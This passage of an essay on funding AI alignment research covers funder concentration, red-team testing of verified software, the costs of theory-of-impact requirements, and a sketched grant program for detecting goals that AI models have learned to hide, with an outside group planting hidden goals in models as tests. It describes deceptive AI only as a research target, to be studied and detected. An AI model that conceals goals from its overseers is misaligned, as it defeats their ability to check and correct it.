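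More funders are arriving. Rough estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) imply that Coefficient Giving's share of total funding will fall from just over 70% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. The next largest sources listed are Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Having more funders will protect unpopular approaches only if the newcomers form their own judgements.

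Most of the reserved money will go to ideas that fail, and some to bad ones. One way to limit the waste is to fund proposals that divide reviewers, since a proposal every reviewer dislikes is more likely to be bad. ARPA-E's directors tended to choose proposals that divided reviewers, without an obvious loss.

### Testing the measures

The case for checking proxies has the strongest support of the six. Blood counts were a proxy that tracked survival in leukaemia and helped patients, while mouse tumours went unchecked as a proxy for decades. DARPA's HACMS program is a good example from computing. It used formally verified software components, which are mathematically proven to meet their specification. A red team then looked for weaknesses by trying to break into real systems that used them, including a manned helicopter. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the components held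 up. The current call for proposals described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* follows the same method, with teams working in eight-week cycles and a central red team attacking each finished system.

Alignment researchers can't test their methods on the systems that worry them most, because those systems don't exist yet. The closest available test is the next generation of models. A funder could require each team to finalize its method, then test it unchanged on a model released later. Models are released often enough that a three-year grant would allow several tests.

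These tests would provide only weak evidence that a method is sound. In the earlier example, one pass on today's tests raised the chance that a method is sound from 50% to 52%, and three passes would raise it only to 57%, even if the tests were independent. If a red team designed a test that sound methods pass 90% of the time and unsound ones 45%, one pass would raise the chance from 50% to 67%. A funder should therefore pay for harder tests before paying for more of them.

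The main obstacle is access, since the companies own the newest models and may refuse to share them with groups whose security is weak.

### Promises a program can keep

The genome project's managers could promise a sequence because they controlled nearly everything it required. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, similarly separates what her program can produce from what depends on others. The program is supposed to produce working tools and demonstrations by the end of 2027. She expects the most important uses to come later, from other people. The program aims to encourage those uses, but its narrow definition of success covers only what it produces before it ends. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified safeguards, but that depended on governments and companies, and ARIA no longer expects agreement in time.

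Resolution says it will speed up progress towards more reliable alignment, or find evidence of why alignment is hard. This goal is honest, but almost any result would satisfy it, as was true of the March of Dimes's description of itself as a "flexible force". Resolution could fix this by naming a few problems and a date by which it expects to solve them or publish what went wrong.

Modest promises normally raise less money. The loss should be smaller for alignment than it was for the NIH because, according to the recruiting post, donors have more money ready than grantmakers can vet grants for.

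### The cost of asking for a theory of impact

All these safeguards work better if researchers supply a theory of impact, which sets out the steps by which their work is meant to serve its goal. The Alignment Project asked applicants for one. It shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, and its staff helped the shortlisted teams improve their theories, plans and budgets over about four weeks. If one person on each team had worked on this full-time, the total would be almost eight years of work, including about three by the 41 teams that received no funding. At £100,000 for a researcher's year, all of that work would cost about 3% of the project's £27 million, which is affordable.

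The effect on what researchers propose is a larger worry. In the invented example of two projects, the hard one had a 10% chance of success and the easy one 80%. Suppose the hard project needs five steps, each with a 63% chance of working, and the easy one needs two steps with a 90% chance each, which gives roughly the same odds. Reviewers who score each theory by how convincing it is will rate the easy project about eight times higher, although the hard one is worth six times more to the mission. Applicants who understand this will propose two-step projects, which is the behaviour the theory was supposed to prevent.

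A researcher on a hard problem may also not know the steps yet. She may invent them to satisfy the form and then feel bound to follow them. The best evidence for this objection is the success of scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute left free to change direction, though that evidence comes from biomedicine, and the institute may have picked unusually good people.

Dropping the requirement would also cause problems. If the chain of steps isn't stated, nobody can ask about the step that fails, as when the wheat breeders' hungry neighbours could not afford the seed. A funder can keep the requirement and avoid much of its harm by scoring a project's value separately from its chance of success. It can also ask researchers to name only one step that could prove false during the grant, and let them revise the rest without penalty. For the most speculative work, it can ask the official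 in charge to justify the grants as a group, because no single project will look convincing.

### A grant program with the safeguards built in

Suppose a foundation has $60 million to spend over four years and wants to know whether people can detect a goal that an AI model has learned to hide. It hires a program officer for those four years. She can fund or end a project with one colleague's signature, and the program closes when she leaves.

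She promises a public record of how often each method finds hidden goals in models released after the method was finished. She doesn't promise safe AI. Her budget looks like this:

| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten teams on approaches that most reviewers favour | $30 million |
| Six smaller teams on approaches that divide reviewers | $12 million |
| An outside group that hides goals in models and runs the tests | $9 million |
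| Computing and secure access to new models | $6 million |
| Six months' pay for teams whose projects end early | $3 million |

Each of the ten main teams writes one page on how its work would help and names a step that could fail within 18 months. The six smaller teams are exempt, and the officer defends them as a group.

At month 18, the outside group gives the main teams a set of models with hidden goals. To keep its funding, a team has to find more of these goals than a researcher who only questions the models and reads their answers. A statistician, an accident investigator and a security expert, none of whom has other ties to the foundation, decide which teams pass.

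Three teams fail. The officer believes one of them is close, so she gives it a single six-month extension and publishes her reason. Many of ARPA-E's failing projects recovered, so ending all three at once would probably be a mistake. The other two teams stop, and she gives their unspent $3.75 million to a new team. The six smaller teams face their first test at month 30, because an earlier test would favour methods that develop quickly.

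The foundation also set conditions at the start for ending the whole program early. If simple questioning finds nine in ten hidden goals in the newest models, the companies can handle the problem themselves and the remaining money should go elsewhere. If no team beats simple questioning by month 30, the officer has to publish that result, and the foundation's board decides whether to continue.

The outside group and the payments to stopped teams cost $12 million, a fifth of the budget and enough to fund four more main teams. In return, the foundation does not have to rely on the teams' own accounts of their results.

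The tests have a serious weakness, because goals that people plant in a model may be easier to find than goals the model picked up by itself. To check for this, the outside group hides goals in several ways and tells the teams about only some of those ways. If a method finds only the goals hidden in the familiar ways, the officer has good reason to doubt that it would find a goal nobody planted.
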